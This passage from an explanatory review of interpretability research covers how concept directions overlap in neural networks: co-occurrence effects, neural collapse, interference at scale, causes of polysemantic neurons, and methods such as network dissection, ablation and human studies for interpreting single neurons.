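Real concepts co-occur in more complicated ways. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same type of network on lists of words. They used the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out common function words such as prepositions. Each input covered 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, with a 1 for every word that occurred in them and a 0 for every other word. The network trained on about 1.6 million of these lists. The concepts were the words, so the researchers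 knew every concept and its direction.

Overlap can help when words occur together. Suppose "December" and "Christmas" always appear together and share one dimension, each with the direction 0.71. When both are present, the activation is 1.41 and each word reads as 0.71 × 1.41 = 1, which is correct. Half of each reading comes from the other word. If one word appears alone, both incorrectly read as 0.5.

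In general, the reading for word i before ReLU is

‖w_i‖² x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (w_i · w_j) x_j + b_i

In the 2022 account, the sum in the middle is mostly noise for the network to minimise and filter out. Prieto and colleagues showed that it can instead be evidence for the word. This works best when a few broad patterns account for most of the co-occurrence. In Elhage and colleagues' joint pairs, the two partners still varied independently in strength, so merging them lost a lot of information.

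Sharing also keeps the weights small. If a network with m dimensions relies entirely on common patterns, the squared lengths of its directions add up to m. A network that represents every concept separately and filters out the interference needs a squared length of about 1 per concept. With 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 words, the total would be 1,000 for the first network and about 10,000 for the second. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is often used in training, therefore favours sharing.

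The number of dimensions affects which strategy a network uses. Prieto and colleagues first tried twelve artificial "months", each of which tended to occur with its neighbours in the calendar, and kept the months and their statistics the same while varying the number of dimensions. With fewer than six dimensions, the directions followed the circular pattern of the calendar. With six to ten, they formed opposite pairs, and with twelve they were all at right angles to each other.

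The networks trained on real text showed a similar effect. With 200 dimensions, words formed clusters by meaning, such as verbs, names and sports. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but they reappeared when training included weight decay. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the months formed a circle, and seasonal words such as "Christmas" and "summer" lay near the months they usually occur in. So "December" raised the reading for "Christmas", while a list of every month had almost no effect on it because the contributions nearly cancelled. As the researchers added dimensions, the months moved to right angles to one another before the Roman numerals did, so groups of words in the same network can be at different stages.

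How well a network reconstructs a word can depend heavily on the other words in the list, as it does for "Beatles". Prieto and colleagues measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average. "Beatles" and the band members' surnames had an R² above 0.5 on real lists but close to 0 when presented alone. In 81% of the test lists that contained "Beatles", the other words improved its reconstruction. When similar words appeared without "Beatles", ReLU and a negative constant usually kept the network from reconstructing it by mistake. A network trained without the related words would presumably have to represent "Beatles" differently or lose it.

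In one network with 800 dimensions, the 522 most frequent words passed an R² threshold of 0.5 when read linearly, and another 4,073 passed only when read nonlinearly. The remaining words, more than half of the vocabulary, apparently failed both ways. Even words with an R² below 0.3 formed clusters by meaning, so a direction close to those of related words is weak evidence that the network represents the word accurately.

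Chance decides which concepts become neighbours when the concepts are equal and independent, but with real words, co-occurrence decides much of the arrangement. In a linear network of this type, the data determine every overlap and leave only the rotation free, because WᵀW must keep exactly the m strongest patterns in the data. This holds as long as no two patterns tie for the last of those m places. The ReLU version has no equally complete theory, but the circle of months in its weights matched the circle in the text.

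Similar clusters and circles appeared with a second collection of text, and in a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) that had to list the words it had seen so far. Both tasks reward a network for remembering words, whereas an ordinary language model has to predict the next one. The task can also shape the directions. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to say whether one US city lay north, south, east or west of another, using data in which no two cities tended to occur together. The network still arranged the cities as a map, because the task depends on their coordinates. Keeping only the coordinate directions lowered its accuracy from 98% to just 93%, while removing them lowered it to 22%. A circle or map therefore doesn't by itself show that co-occurrence produced the arrangement.

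### Grouping concepts by the subspaces they share

When a layer has thousands of concepts, the overlaps between pairs are hard to survey. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, propose using WWᵀ, a matrix with one row and column for each dimension of the layer rather than for each concept. It measures the total squared length of the concept directions along each axis of the space, and it does not depend on the order in which the concepts are listed.

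In their example, a layer has three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a plane, and "heads" and "tails" form an opposite pair at right angles to it. WWᵀ stretches every vector in the plane by 1.5 and every vector along the remaining axis by 2. The method splits the space into subspaces with different stretch factors and calculates how much of each concept's squared length lies in each subspace. A concept that lies entirely in one subspace interferes only with other concepts there, and its capacity share is its squared length divided by the stretch factor. The share is 1/1.5 = 2/3 for each hand sign and 1/2 for each side of the coin.

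Ivanov and colleagues prove that if the capacity shares add up to the full number of dimensions, every concept lies in a single subspace of this kind. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues had already shown that such arrangements fall into blocks at right angles to each other. With the new method, researchers can look for these groups in the weights without knowing in advance which concepts belong together, and can see how far a concept is spread over several groups when the division is imperfect.

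In 3,200 toy networks with 1,024 equally important concepts and between 16 and 512 dimensions, the shares added up to nearly the full number of dimensions. The total fell slightly short when concepts were very rare, and a few concepts were then spread over many subspaces. Ivanov and colleagues verified the condition only in toy models, and it does not always hold even in small networks, such as the earlier one with 160 rare concepts in 20 dimensions.

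Groups with the same stretch factor also end up in the same subspace. For example, three opposite pairs at right angles to each other all have a factor of 2, so WWᵀ cannot separate them, even though the pairs do not interfere with each other. Finding the pairs requires looking at the overlaps between the six directions.

Ivanov and colleagues distinguish two reasons why concepts share a subspace. Some, such as marine biology and abstract algebra, share one because they almost never occur together. Others, such as the days of the week, share one because their relationship matters. The shape that the concepts form may not be enough to tell which reason applies. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in their example, but so do three unrelated, equally rare concepts in the networks of Elhage and colleagues.

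### Classifiers, where the answer is exact

A simple formula gives the angles for image classifiers with equally common classes. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 networks of three standard designs on seven image collections. Within each collection, they used the same number of training images for every class, and they kept training long after the networks classified almost all of these images correctly.

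They observed four changes in the last hidden layer, which they called neural collapse. The activation patterns of all training images in a class moved towards the class average. Measured from the overall average, the class averages became equally long and equally far apart. Each class's weights came to point in the same direction as its average. Finally, the network came to pick the class with the nearest average. The last layer thus formed a Voronoi partition with the class averages as prototypes.

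The angle follows from a short calculation. Suppose K directions of length 1 all have the same cosine, c, with each other. Because they are measured from the overall average, they add up to zero. The squared length of their sum is K + K(K − 1)c, and setting this to zero gives

c = −1/(K − 1)

No arrangement can make all the cosines lower than this, because the squared length of the sum would then be negative. For two, three and four classes, the arrangements are the opposite pair, the triangle and the tetrahedron found in the toy networks.

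| Classes | Cosine between any two | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 180° |
| 3 | −0.5 | 120° |
| 4 | −0.33 | 109.5° |
| 10 | −0.11 | 96.4° |
| 11 | −0.1 | 95.7° |
| 1,000 | −0.001 | 90.1° |

Adding a third class to two changes the angle between the original classes by 60 degrees, while adding an eleventh to ten changes every angle by less than one degree. All the classes depend on each other in both cases, but each one has only a tiny effect when there are many.

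The formula depends only on the number of classes. In a fully collapsed network, "cat" is exactly as far from "dog" as from "truck", and replacing "truck" with "ship" would leave the angles the same. Chance still determines the rotation. In a pentagon it also determines which concepts are neighbours, but here every class is equally close to every other.

Nobody has a general proof that training a deep network leads to this arrangement. Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, proved a version of this for a simplified problem. They kept the final layer's class weights but replaced the rest of the network with activation patterns that could take any values within a limit on their average squared length. The class weights had a similar limit. With equally common classes and enough dimensions, every best solution of this problem has the angles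 in the table.

Real networks match the ideal less well on images outside the training set. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) confirmed the collapse on training images but found that it failed on test images for a standard network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* goes further, citing measurements from deep networks and from the part of the brain's visual cortex that handles objects that do not support the hypothesis. The exact angles are best understood as a limit that class averages can approach during training, and much of the variation between individual images may remain.

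### Too few dimensions for equal angles

K equally spaced directions need at least K − 1 dimensions. Image classifiers usually have far more, but a language model that chooses among 50,000 possible next words from a layer with 4,000 dimensions has too few, so some classes have to be closer together than others.

In three dimensions, four classes can all be 109.5 degrees apart. With five classes, the closest two can be at most 90 degrees apart. A sixth class fits without reducing this angle, and a seventh lowers it to about 78 degrees. The effect of adding a class therefore depends on how many there already are, and it does not always shrink steadily, although the formula for ample space might suggest that it does.

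Five classes in three dimensions also have no single best arrangement by this measure. Two can be at opposite poles with the other three around the equator, and those three can shift as long as they stay at least 90 degrees apart. The toy networks spaced the three evenly, as a triangle, but a classifier trained to minimise a different error may not. If the five classes were interchangeable, each of the ten possible pairs would be equally likely to end up at the poles. Real classes differ in how easily a network confuses them, so the data would presumably influence which pair does.

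### Rare classes that merge

Unequal class sizes can disrupt the arrangement even when there are plenty of dimensions. Fang and colleagues considered large classes that all have the same number of examples and small classes that all have the same lower number. As the ratio of the larger number to the smaller rises, the weights of the small classes move closer together, and above a certain ratio they become identical. For any given image, the network then gives all the small classes the same score, so it cannot tell them apart. Fang and colleagues call this minority collapse.

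They predicted the effect from their simplified problem and then tested it on CIFAR-10. Seven classes kept all 5,000 of their training images, and the other three had fewer. As the ratio increased, the average cosine between the weights of the three small classes rose, reaching 1 close to the predicted ratio. Even below that point, the small classes were closer to each other than the large ones were.

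The network had enough dimensions to separate all ten classes, but the total size of its weights and activations was limited. Training minimises the average error over all examples. If the three small classes had 50 images each, they would make up only 0.4% of the data, so separating them would reduce the average error only slightly. Using the same weight for the large classes would reduce it more.

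A class with 100 images gets its own direction if every other class also has 100. If some of the other classes grow large enough, it shares a direction with the remaining small classes, even though it still has 100 images. In the simplified problem, the class sizes and the limits on weights and activations determine whether this happens, and only the rotation of the whole arrangement is arbitrary.

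## How strong is the dependence in large trained models?

When five concepts share two dimensions, making one of them rarer can change the directions of the other four. A layer of a large language model has thousands of dimensions, and a short calculation suggests that any one concept should have little effect on any other. The same calculation shows that many concepts together can still have a meaningful effect.

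### Small overlaps that add up

If every concept has a random direction of length 1 in a space with m dimensions, two directions typically overlap by about 1/√m. We can rotate the space so that the first direction lies along the first axis, and the overlap is then the second direction's coordinate on that axis. The squares of the second direction's m coordinates add up to 1, and no axis is special, so each square averages 1/m. With 4,096 dimensions, the typical overlap is about 1/64, or 0.016. A concept that is active at strength 1 therefore shifts the reading of another by about 0.016, up or down.

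Training cannot reduce the typical overlap much below its value for random directions. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound on the total squared overlap of N directions of length 1. In m dimensions, this makes the average squared overlap per pair at least (N − m)/(m(N − 1)). For 50,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions, the typical overlap (the square root of that average) is at least 0.0150, compared with 0.0156 for random directions. Training has much more influence over which concepts overlap than over the typical amount of overlap.

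Interference grows as more concepts become active. Their contributions have random signs and partly cancel, so k active concepts of strength 1 produce noise of about √(k/m). With 100 active concepts, that is 10/64, or about 0.16. This noise does not depend on how many concepts the network has stored, because a concept absent from the input adds nothing to the activations. Storing more concepts does harm only by adding more readings that may be high by chance.

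Suppose a network with 4,096 dimensions counts a concept as present when its reading is above 0.75.

| Concepts stored | Concepts active | Typical noise | Absent concepts counted as present | Active concepts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 million | 100 | 0.16 | about 1 | about 5 |
| 4 million | 100 | 0.16 | about 3 | about 5 |
| 1 million | 400 | 0.31 | about 8,200 | about 85 |

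Storing four times as many concepts adds about two false detections per input. Having four times as many active at once adds thousands.

These figures are averages over random combinations of concepts. In the worst case, all the contributions have the same sign, and k active concepts shift a reading by k/√m. Keeping that shift below 0.5 with 100 active concepts would take 40,000 dimensions. Shi and colleagues report a proof by Garg and colleagues (2026) that a single linear readout cannot do much better if it has to work for every combination of a small number of active concepts. The number of dimensions it needs grows nearly with the square of the number of active concepts, but only with the logarithm of the number stored. A decoder that searches for the few concepts that best explain the activations can work with far fewer dimensions, and the number it needs grows roughly in proportion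 to the number of active concepts.

Removing one concept from such a network would change each other concept's reading by about 0.016 on inputs that contain the removed concept, and not at all on other inputs. But the calculation assumes that directions are random and that the active concepts are unrelated. The networks that Prieto and colleagues trained on word lists gave related words much larger overlaps, and related words tend to occur together. Five active related concepts, each with an overlap of 0.2, together shift a concept's reading by 1, as much as the concept itself does at full strength. Another 95 active but unrelated concepts together shift it by only about 0.15.

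### Overlap and loss as models widen

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) measured overlaps in four families of language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token (a word or part of a word) as one concept and took its direction from the model's final matrix, which scores every token as a possible next token. After they scaled all the directions to length 1, the mean squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m as the model width m increased.

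The models' loss followed a similar rule. Liu and colleagues split it into a constant, which covers factors such as the unpredictability of language, and a part that shrinks with width m as 1/m^α. The best fit for α was 0.91 ± 0.04, so doubling the width removes about 47% of the second part. If interference caused all of that part, α should be close to 1, because squared overlaps fall as 1/m.

To explain the pattern, they trained toy networks like those of Elhage and colleagues, with up to 10,240 concepts, some much more common than others. They controlled the amount of superposition by changing only the weight decay. With ordinary weight decay, the network represented little more than the most common concepts, and its loss came mainly from those it left out. With a modified rule that pulled every direction towards length 1, it represented nearly all the concepts with overlapping directions.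 The loss then fell as 1/m for a wide range of concept frequencies and was roughly proportional to the number of concepts active at once, as expected if squared noise of k/m causes it.

When a network represents only the most common concepts, removing one makes room for another that it had left out. Removing one hardly changes how the network represents the others if it represents them all with small overlaps. Strong superposition may therefore make a concept less dependent on any single other concept, although almost all the others interfere with it a little.

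In the toy networks, rare concepts were less protected than common ones, which had longer directions and overlaps close to the theoretical minimum. In m dimensions, about m²/2 directions can have overlaps this small, and the remaining concepts had larger ones. With 4,096 dimensions, that is about 8.4 million directions, far more than the number of tokens in a typical vocabulary. But a language model also has to represent concepts that don't correspond to any single token, and nobody knows how many of those there are.

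The measurements on real models are weaker evidence than the close match in exponents suggests. Random directions in m dimensions also have a mean squared overlap of 1/m, so this match does not show how training arranged the tokens. An average over all pairs can also stay low when a few pairs overlap strongly. In a model with 50,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions, giving every token ten close neighbours with an overlap of 0.5 would raise the mean squared overlap by only about a fifth.

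Loss also depends on what happens in all the layers, and wider models are usually deeper. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that processing errors in the layers probably contribute to the loss, and that their exponent could reflect both. Shi and colleagues conclude that the match does not identify the cause. A better test would be whether interference predicts how the loss changes when researchers alter the width or the concept frequencies.

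### The same concepts in models of seven sizes

Average overlaps cannot show what happens to a particular concept as models get larger. An earlier study, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), followed individual concepts across seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, all trained on the same text.

The researchers used probes, simple classifiers that try to detect a concept from a model's activations. Each probe could use at most k neurons from one layer, with k ranging from 1 to 256. If a probe with one neuron works as well as one with 256, the model has concentrated the concept in that neuron, or in something close to it. They tested over 100 concepts in ten categories, including languages, programming languages, parts of speech and the occupations of famous people.

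On average, larger models concentrated concepts in fewer neurons, but the effect varied. Programming languages and facts about people became more concentrated with size. The concentration of parts of speech and compound words hardly changed, which counts against a strong dependence on the number of neurons. Some simple properties of the text were most concentrated in the smallest models. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a small model may have one neuron for words in capitals, whereas a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in computer code and shouting on the internet. Having more neurons can therefore spread a concept out by allowing finer distinctions.

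How much a concept depends on others also varies with its layer. The early layers have to recognise huge numbers of word combinations, such as "social security", whose meanings differ from those of their separate words. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons that each responded to "social security" and to many unrelated phrases, but none reserved for it. The sum of the three neurons' activations distinguished the phrase almost perfectly from everything else they tested. In the middle layers, by contrast, some neurons seemed to respond only to French text or to code in the Go programming language. The large weights and negative constants that toy models use for superposition were most common in the first quarter of the layers.

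They also tested whether the models used these neurons. Setting one French neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model, but by only 0.2% in the largest. The largest model has about 44 times as many neurons, and the effect was 40 times smaller. These ratios may be close only by coincidence, since they come from one concept and two models. The larger model may have spread French over more neurons, or kept several neurons that can do the same job.

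A concept can need several neurons without being in superposition. A model could recognise athletes with separate neurons for footballers, basketball players and so on, each with a clear meaning. Gurnee and colleagues note that one can detect this case by checking whether only one of the neurons is active for each athlete. The check fails if the model instead combines neurons for "living", "female" and "footballer", because all three are active together.

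All seven models were trained on the same text, but they did not all learn the same concepts. A larger model has more room for French but also learns many things that a smaller one misses, so the experiment changed both the capacity and the number of concepts competing for it. Separating the two effects would require training models of the same size with and without a particular group of concepts. The largest of the seven was also much smaller than the leading models of its time, and the researchers warn that important effects may appear only at greater scale.

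### Other reasons why a neuron responds to several concepts

Competition for room is one possible cause of polysemantic neurons. Another is that the concepts share a word. A neuron that is active for "bank" in texts about both rivers and money may respond to the word rather than to either meaning. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) identifies this as an overlooked confound in measures of superposition. To test for this, one can compare the neuron's response to the same word in another sense with its response to another word in the same sense. But shared words cannot explain every case. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

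Chance can also produce polysemantic neurons. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte and colleagues, 2024) uses this to explain why they appear even in networks with enough neurons for each concept to have its own. Before training, the weights are random, so one neuron may happen to respond to dogs more strongly than the other neurons do. Training strengthens that response. If training also favours having few active neurons, this neuron ends up as the only one representing dogs. If it also happened to have the strongest response to aeroplanes, it may end up representing both.

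With n concepts and m neurons, the probability that two given concepts start with the same strongest neuron is 1/m. In Lecomte and colleagues' toy network, both can keep that neuron only if one drives it up and the other drives it down, which halves the probability. There are about n²/2 pairs of concepts, so about n²/(4m) pairs should end up sharing a neuron. For 256 concepts, that is 64 pairs with 256 neurons and 4 with 4,096. Their experiments covered this range and agreed with the formula fairly well.

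The toy network saw only one concept at a time, so sharing a neuron never caused an error. If dogs and aeroplanes often appeared together, training would tend to separate them. But most unrelated concepts seldom occur together, so showing one concept at a time is a plausible simplification. Sharing a neuron also makes a representation holistic, because dogs would have had the neuron to themselves if the network had not learned about aeroplanes. However, the representation of dogs depends only on the one concept it happens to share a neuron with.

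Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) focus on the training method instead. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* compares networks that each draw a single image. Each network takes a pixel's position as input and outputs its colour, so a single picture can show a hidden neuron's response to every possible input. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, an experiment in which networks evolved without a fixed target. The researchers trained others in the usual way to reproduce the same images, including one of a skull.

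The evolved and trained networks produced the same outputs, but their hidden neurons were very different. The evolved networks came close to having a separate part for each aspect of the image. Kumar and colleagues call the trained networks fractured, because they split one concept into disconnected duplicates, and entangled, because aspects that should be independent affected each other. To illustrate entanglement, they imagine an image generator in which the neurons that change a person's hair colour also change the leaves in the background.

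Limited room explains fracture poorly, because a network that is short of space should not store the same thing twice. The evolved networks also show that tidy solutions exist, so if a trained network at least as large is still tangled, it did not need the tangle to fit everything in. However, these networks are tiny, and it is only a hypothesis that large models have the same problem. Kumar and colleagues also do not claim that gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps, always produces tangled networks, and they expect similar results from other methods that aim at a single fixed target. The toy networks of Liu and colleagues give some independent support to the idea that training matters, because changing only the weight decay changed how many concepts shared the dimensions.

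Each explanation makes different predictions about what would happen if researchers changed the network.

| Explanation for a shared neuron | If the layer has more neurons | If training leaves out a concept to which the neuron does not respond |
|---|---|---|
| Limited room | Sharing falls, and ends once every concept has its own dimension | The remaining concepts may share less |
| Chance | Sharing falls, but some remains with room to spare | Almost no change, given the same starting weights |
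| Training method | The tangle remains unless the method changes | No systematic change |
| Shared word | The neuron may still respond to the word | Almost no change |

Adding neurons is a weak test of whether concepts share neurons because of limited capacity or by chance, since sharing falls in both cases and nobody knows how many concepts a language model has. Leaving out a concept is a better test. Gurnee and colleagues varied only the size of the network, so chance or the training method could still explain some of the shared neurons they found.

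Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, are more confident about superposition than Barez and colleagues. They write that there is ample evidence for it but that a principled account of why it arises has been lacking. The evidence that directions overlap is stronger than the evidence about why they overlap, and the claim that a capacity limit makes concepts depend on each other requires evidence about why.

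### Do different models end up alike?

If concepts depended heavily on a network's size and on everything else it learned, differently trained networks should represent the same things in different ways. But *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that networks represent the relations between things more similarly as they become larger and more capable, even if one learns from images and another from text. Barez and colleagues treat both this proposal and universality, the idea that different networks learn the same features, as hypotheses.

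Tests of convergence usually compare the similarities between inputs in one network with those in another, as Laakso and Cottrell did for colours. Close agreement between a small and a large model would be good evidence that the number of neurons barely affects the overall arrangement. But like the colour experiments, it would not show whether a concept's direction depends on the other concepts, because two models trained on web text learn mostly the same concepts at similar frequencies. Their directions for "dog" would match even if the other concepts completely determined them.

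Agreement between an image model and a language model is more informative because what they learn differs more. But both learn from a world where dogs resemble wolves more than they resemble trucks, and often occur in the same settings. The strongest evidence against dependence would come from models that learned very different sets of concepts but still represented the few they shared in the same way.

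A single similarity score can also miss large changes in a few concepts. Suppose two networks represent the same 1,000 concepts, but ten of these have completely different overlaps in the second network. Those ten appear in about 2% of the 499,500 pairs, so the correlation between the two lists of overlaps would still be about 0.98. The result can also depend on which measure is used, as it did for Townsend's face-recognition networks.

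Kumar and colleagues are sceptical for a different reason. They criticise what they call representational optimism, the hope that good representations develop on their own as networks and data grow. In their experiments, even identical outputs did not guarantee similar internal representations, so two large models that perform equally well could still organise their concepts differently. Similar performance is therefore not enough to establish that large models converge, although the result does not refute convergence, because large models learn from far more varied data than one image.

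Theory gives some support to a weaker form of convergence. According to Klindt and colleagues, networks trained for classification recover the underlying features of the data "up to linear mixing". Under the theory's conditions, replacing each activation with a weighted sum of activations can turn one network's representation into another's. A weighted sum can change the angles between directions, however, so two networks can contain the same concepts and still differ in how much of a dimension each concept has to itself. Suppose one network represents two concepts along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another represents them along (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). A linear mixture converts either representation into the other, and a suitable linear readout recovers both concepts perfectly from each. But the concepts have an overlap of 0 and a capacity share of 1 each in the first network, compared with an overlap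 of 0.6 and a share of about 0.74 each in the second.

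## What can a single neuron tell us about a concept?

Two networks can represent the same concepts but spread them differently over their neurons, so a neuron in one may have no counterpart in the other. Researchers often study single neurons anyway, because a neuron is easy to find and gives one number per input. They usually collect the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly and name it after what those inputs have in common, calling it "the dog neuron" if the inputs are all dogs.

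### From "active for dogs" to "represents dogs"

The name can mislead in two ways, because the neuron may also serve other concepts, and other neurons may also carry "dog".

Suppose a neuron is active for 90% of pictures of dogs and 2% of other pictures, and one picture in 100 shows a dog. Among 10,000 pictures, it is active for 90 of the 100 dogs and 198 of the other 9,900 pictures, so less than a third of the pictures that activate it show a dog. If half the pictures showed dogs, 98% of the pictures that activate it would. How well the name "dog neuron" fits therefore depends on what else is in the data.

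*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* separates the question of which neurons are active for every instance of a concept from the question of which inputs activate a given neuron. In its illustration, three neurons cover all tigers, but one of them also covers cars. Real neurons can respond to stranger combinations. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes three neurons that Dreyer and colleagues found in the image classifier ResNet50. One responds to lipstick and wild boars, another to hedge mazes and toy terriers, and a third to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks.

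Because ReLU acts on each neuron separately, training may tend to align concepts with individual neurons rather than with other directions, but we can find out how closely they align only by experiment.

### Network dissection

An early way to interpret a neuron was to adjust an image's pixels until the neuron was as active as possible. Freiesleben objects that the result varies with the starting image and the exact goal of the adjustment, and that people may then see the concepts they hope to find. Network dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, is more systematic. It uses images in which people have marked where each concept appears. A unit in a convolutional classifier applies the same weights at every position in the image, so its activations form a map. The researchers compared the most active part of that map with the marked region. The score is the area the two share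 divided by the area at least one of them covers.

Freiesleben reports that even the best examples score at most 0.30, and that a score of 0.04 was enough to count a unit as a detector. If the active part and the marked region each cover 100 small squares, a score of 0.30 means they share 46 squares, and eight shared squares are enough to pass the threshold. If each region covers 1% of the picture, they would share about one square by chance. A unit that barely passes therefore has a real connection to the concept, but it misses over 90% of the concept's area.

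When Bau and colleagues rotated the axes so that each one mixed several units, the axes matched human concepts less well. This is good evidence that neurons are better places to look for concepts than arbitrary directions. In deeper and wider networks, more concepts matched a single unit. A capacity limit would explain why width helps, but a wider network also has more units that could pass a low threshold by chance.

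The matches between concepts and units were far from one to one. According to Freiesleben, only about a quarter of the concepts matched any unit, while up to 37 units in one network matched "airplane".

### Removing units

A match between two regions does not show that the network uses the unit. In 2018, Zhou and colleagues tested whether networks use such units by removing them. Freiesleben reports that removal hardly affected overall performance but reduced performance on individual classes by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case. He expects that removing all 37 airplane units would only slightly reduce the network's ability to detect airplanes, and takes this as evidence that they do not represent the concept.

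That does not follow if the 8% comes from removing units one at a time. Suppose each of the 37 units adds 1 to the score for "airplane", and the next-best class scores 30. "Airplane" still wins 31 to 30 without any six of the units, but it loses 30 to 29 without eight. Removing each unit separately would suggest that none of them matters, although together they determine the answer.

The removal test that Freiesleben requires can show whether a concept depends on one unit. But a network with several perfect aeroplane detectors would fail this test if the researcher removed only one. The French neurons that Gurnee and colleagues studied may be an example, since removing one did much less damage in the largest model than in the smallest.

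### Training for or against selective neurons

Leavitt and Morcos tested whether networks need neurons that favour particular classes by adding a term to the training error that encouraged or discouraged such selectivity. Freiesleben reports that discouraging it sometimes improved performance, while encouraging it made performance worse. In a second study, networks with less selective neurons coped better with natural changes in their inputs, but networks with more selective neurons sometimes better resisted attacks that calculate changes to an input to make the network get it wrong.

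A network can therefore classify well without class-selective neurons. But this does not show that such neurons are unused in the networks that have them, because a network trained without them may learn another way to classify. A neuron can also be selective for a concept without being selective for a class. For example, a neuron that responds only to wheels would be active for cars, buses and bicycles.

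Changing the training error made the code more or less local while the concepts stayed the same, as it did in the small networks trained with different error measures. Performance fell when training encouraged selectivity, which suggests that a local code can hurt performance. One possible reason is that neurons reserved for single classes cannot represent properties, such as stripes, that help to recognise several classes.

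### Can people see what a neuron responds to?

Neurons might still be the most useful units for people who want to understand a network. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) compares neurons with directions that an algorithm found in the same layers. The researchers recruited 481 people for three online experiments, which used 80 neurons from each of two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16.

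In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron and nine that barely did, then chose which of two new images belonged with the first nine. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Other participants did the same task for directions instead of neurons. To find a direction to compare with each neuron, the researchers took the 300 images that activated the neuron most and approximated the whole layer's activations on them as sums of ten directions, without using negative numbers. They then kept the direction that was most often the strongest of the ten.

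In the first experiment, people could solve some trials from the subject of the images alone. If the nine contrast images all showed monkeys, for example, they could pick the new image without a monkey and never notice the pattern that mattered. So in the other two experiments, the researchers chose contrast images from the same or related categories.

| Experiment | Correct answers for neurons | Correct answers for directions |
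|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, any contrast images | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, contrast images from similar categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, contrast images from similar categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Assuming people guessed whenever they didn't recognise the pattern, they recognised it in 52% of the neuron trials and 70% of the direction trials in the second experiment. In both networks, people did better with directions from deeper layers, but there was no reliable trend with depth for neurons. The networks' outputs were also at least as sensitive to the directions as to the neurons.

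ResNet50 and VGG16 seemed about equally easy to understand when judged by their neurons, but ResNet50 seemed easier when judged by its directions. Colin and colleagues found that ResNet50's directions were spread over more neurons than VGG16's. On their scale, a direction along one neuron's axis scores 1 and a direction spread evenly over every neuron scores 0. ResNet50 averaged 0.40 and VGG16 averaged 0.45. In a layer with 256 neurons, a direction with equal weights on 100 neurons and zero weight on the rest would score 0.40. They interpreted the lower score as a sign of more superposition, but a concept can also use many neurons when the layer has plenty of room.

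The comparison favours directions because, for each neuron, participants saw only the most prominent of ten. The experiments do not show whether the other nine would have made sense to them. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that choosing similar contrast images only partly solved the problem of subject matter, and that they did not test directions learned from a whole layer's activations.

### Is the fault in our vocabulary?

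People may fail to recognise a neuron's pattern because they are looking for the wrong kind of pattern. A comment on *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes a hypothetical neuron that becomes more active when a system gets warmer, and sometimes when two separate gases mix. The neuron seems to have two unrelated meanings to someone who doesn't know about entropy, which rises in both cases.

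In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay of October 2026, Cammarata argues that most apparently polysemantic neurons are like this. He had helped to establish the opposite view, whose best-known example is a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. *What are polysemantic neurons* argues that these have nothing relevant in common. If the neuron detected sleekness, for example, snakes and ferrets should activate it too, but researchers who tested such neurons found that they responded only to cats and cars.

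Cammarata now says that the neuron detects V shapes. The Hindustan Times reported in *AI models may not be so opaque after all* that the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These extra cases matter because almost any two things have something in common. A unifying description is convincing only if it correctly predicts how the neuron responds to other inputs, including ones that should not activate it.

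Some neurons in language models also have a simpler meaning than their inputs suggest. Cammarata, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *I Can See Everything*, describes a neuron that responded mainly to "pr", but also to some encoded web addresses and Bengali text that turned out to contain "pr" words once decoded or translated. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* found a similar pattern in GPT-2, where 67.3% of the neurons that detected a particular word responded to it regardless of its sense, and only 0.1% were selective for one sense. The word itself may fully describe what many of these neurons detect.

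However, broader descriptions can make the claim too easy to satisfy. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* treats the set of inputs that activate a neuron as a concept, so a neuron is polysemantic only relative to human vocabulary. By that standard, every neuron has exactly one concept. Cammarata makes the stronger claim that people can recognise the concept if they look carefully enough.

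Cammarata also allows the concept to branch. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He calls this recursive generalisation. It differs from superposition because the neuron takes on a new input that is related to an old one, rather than an unrelated input that happens to cause little interference. But after enough steps, the first and last inputs may be related only through the inputs between them.

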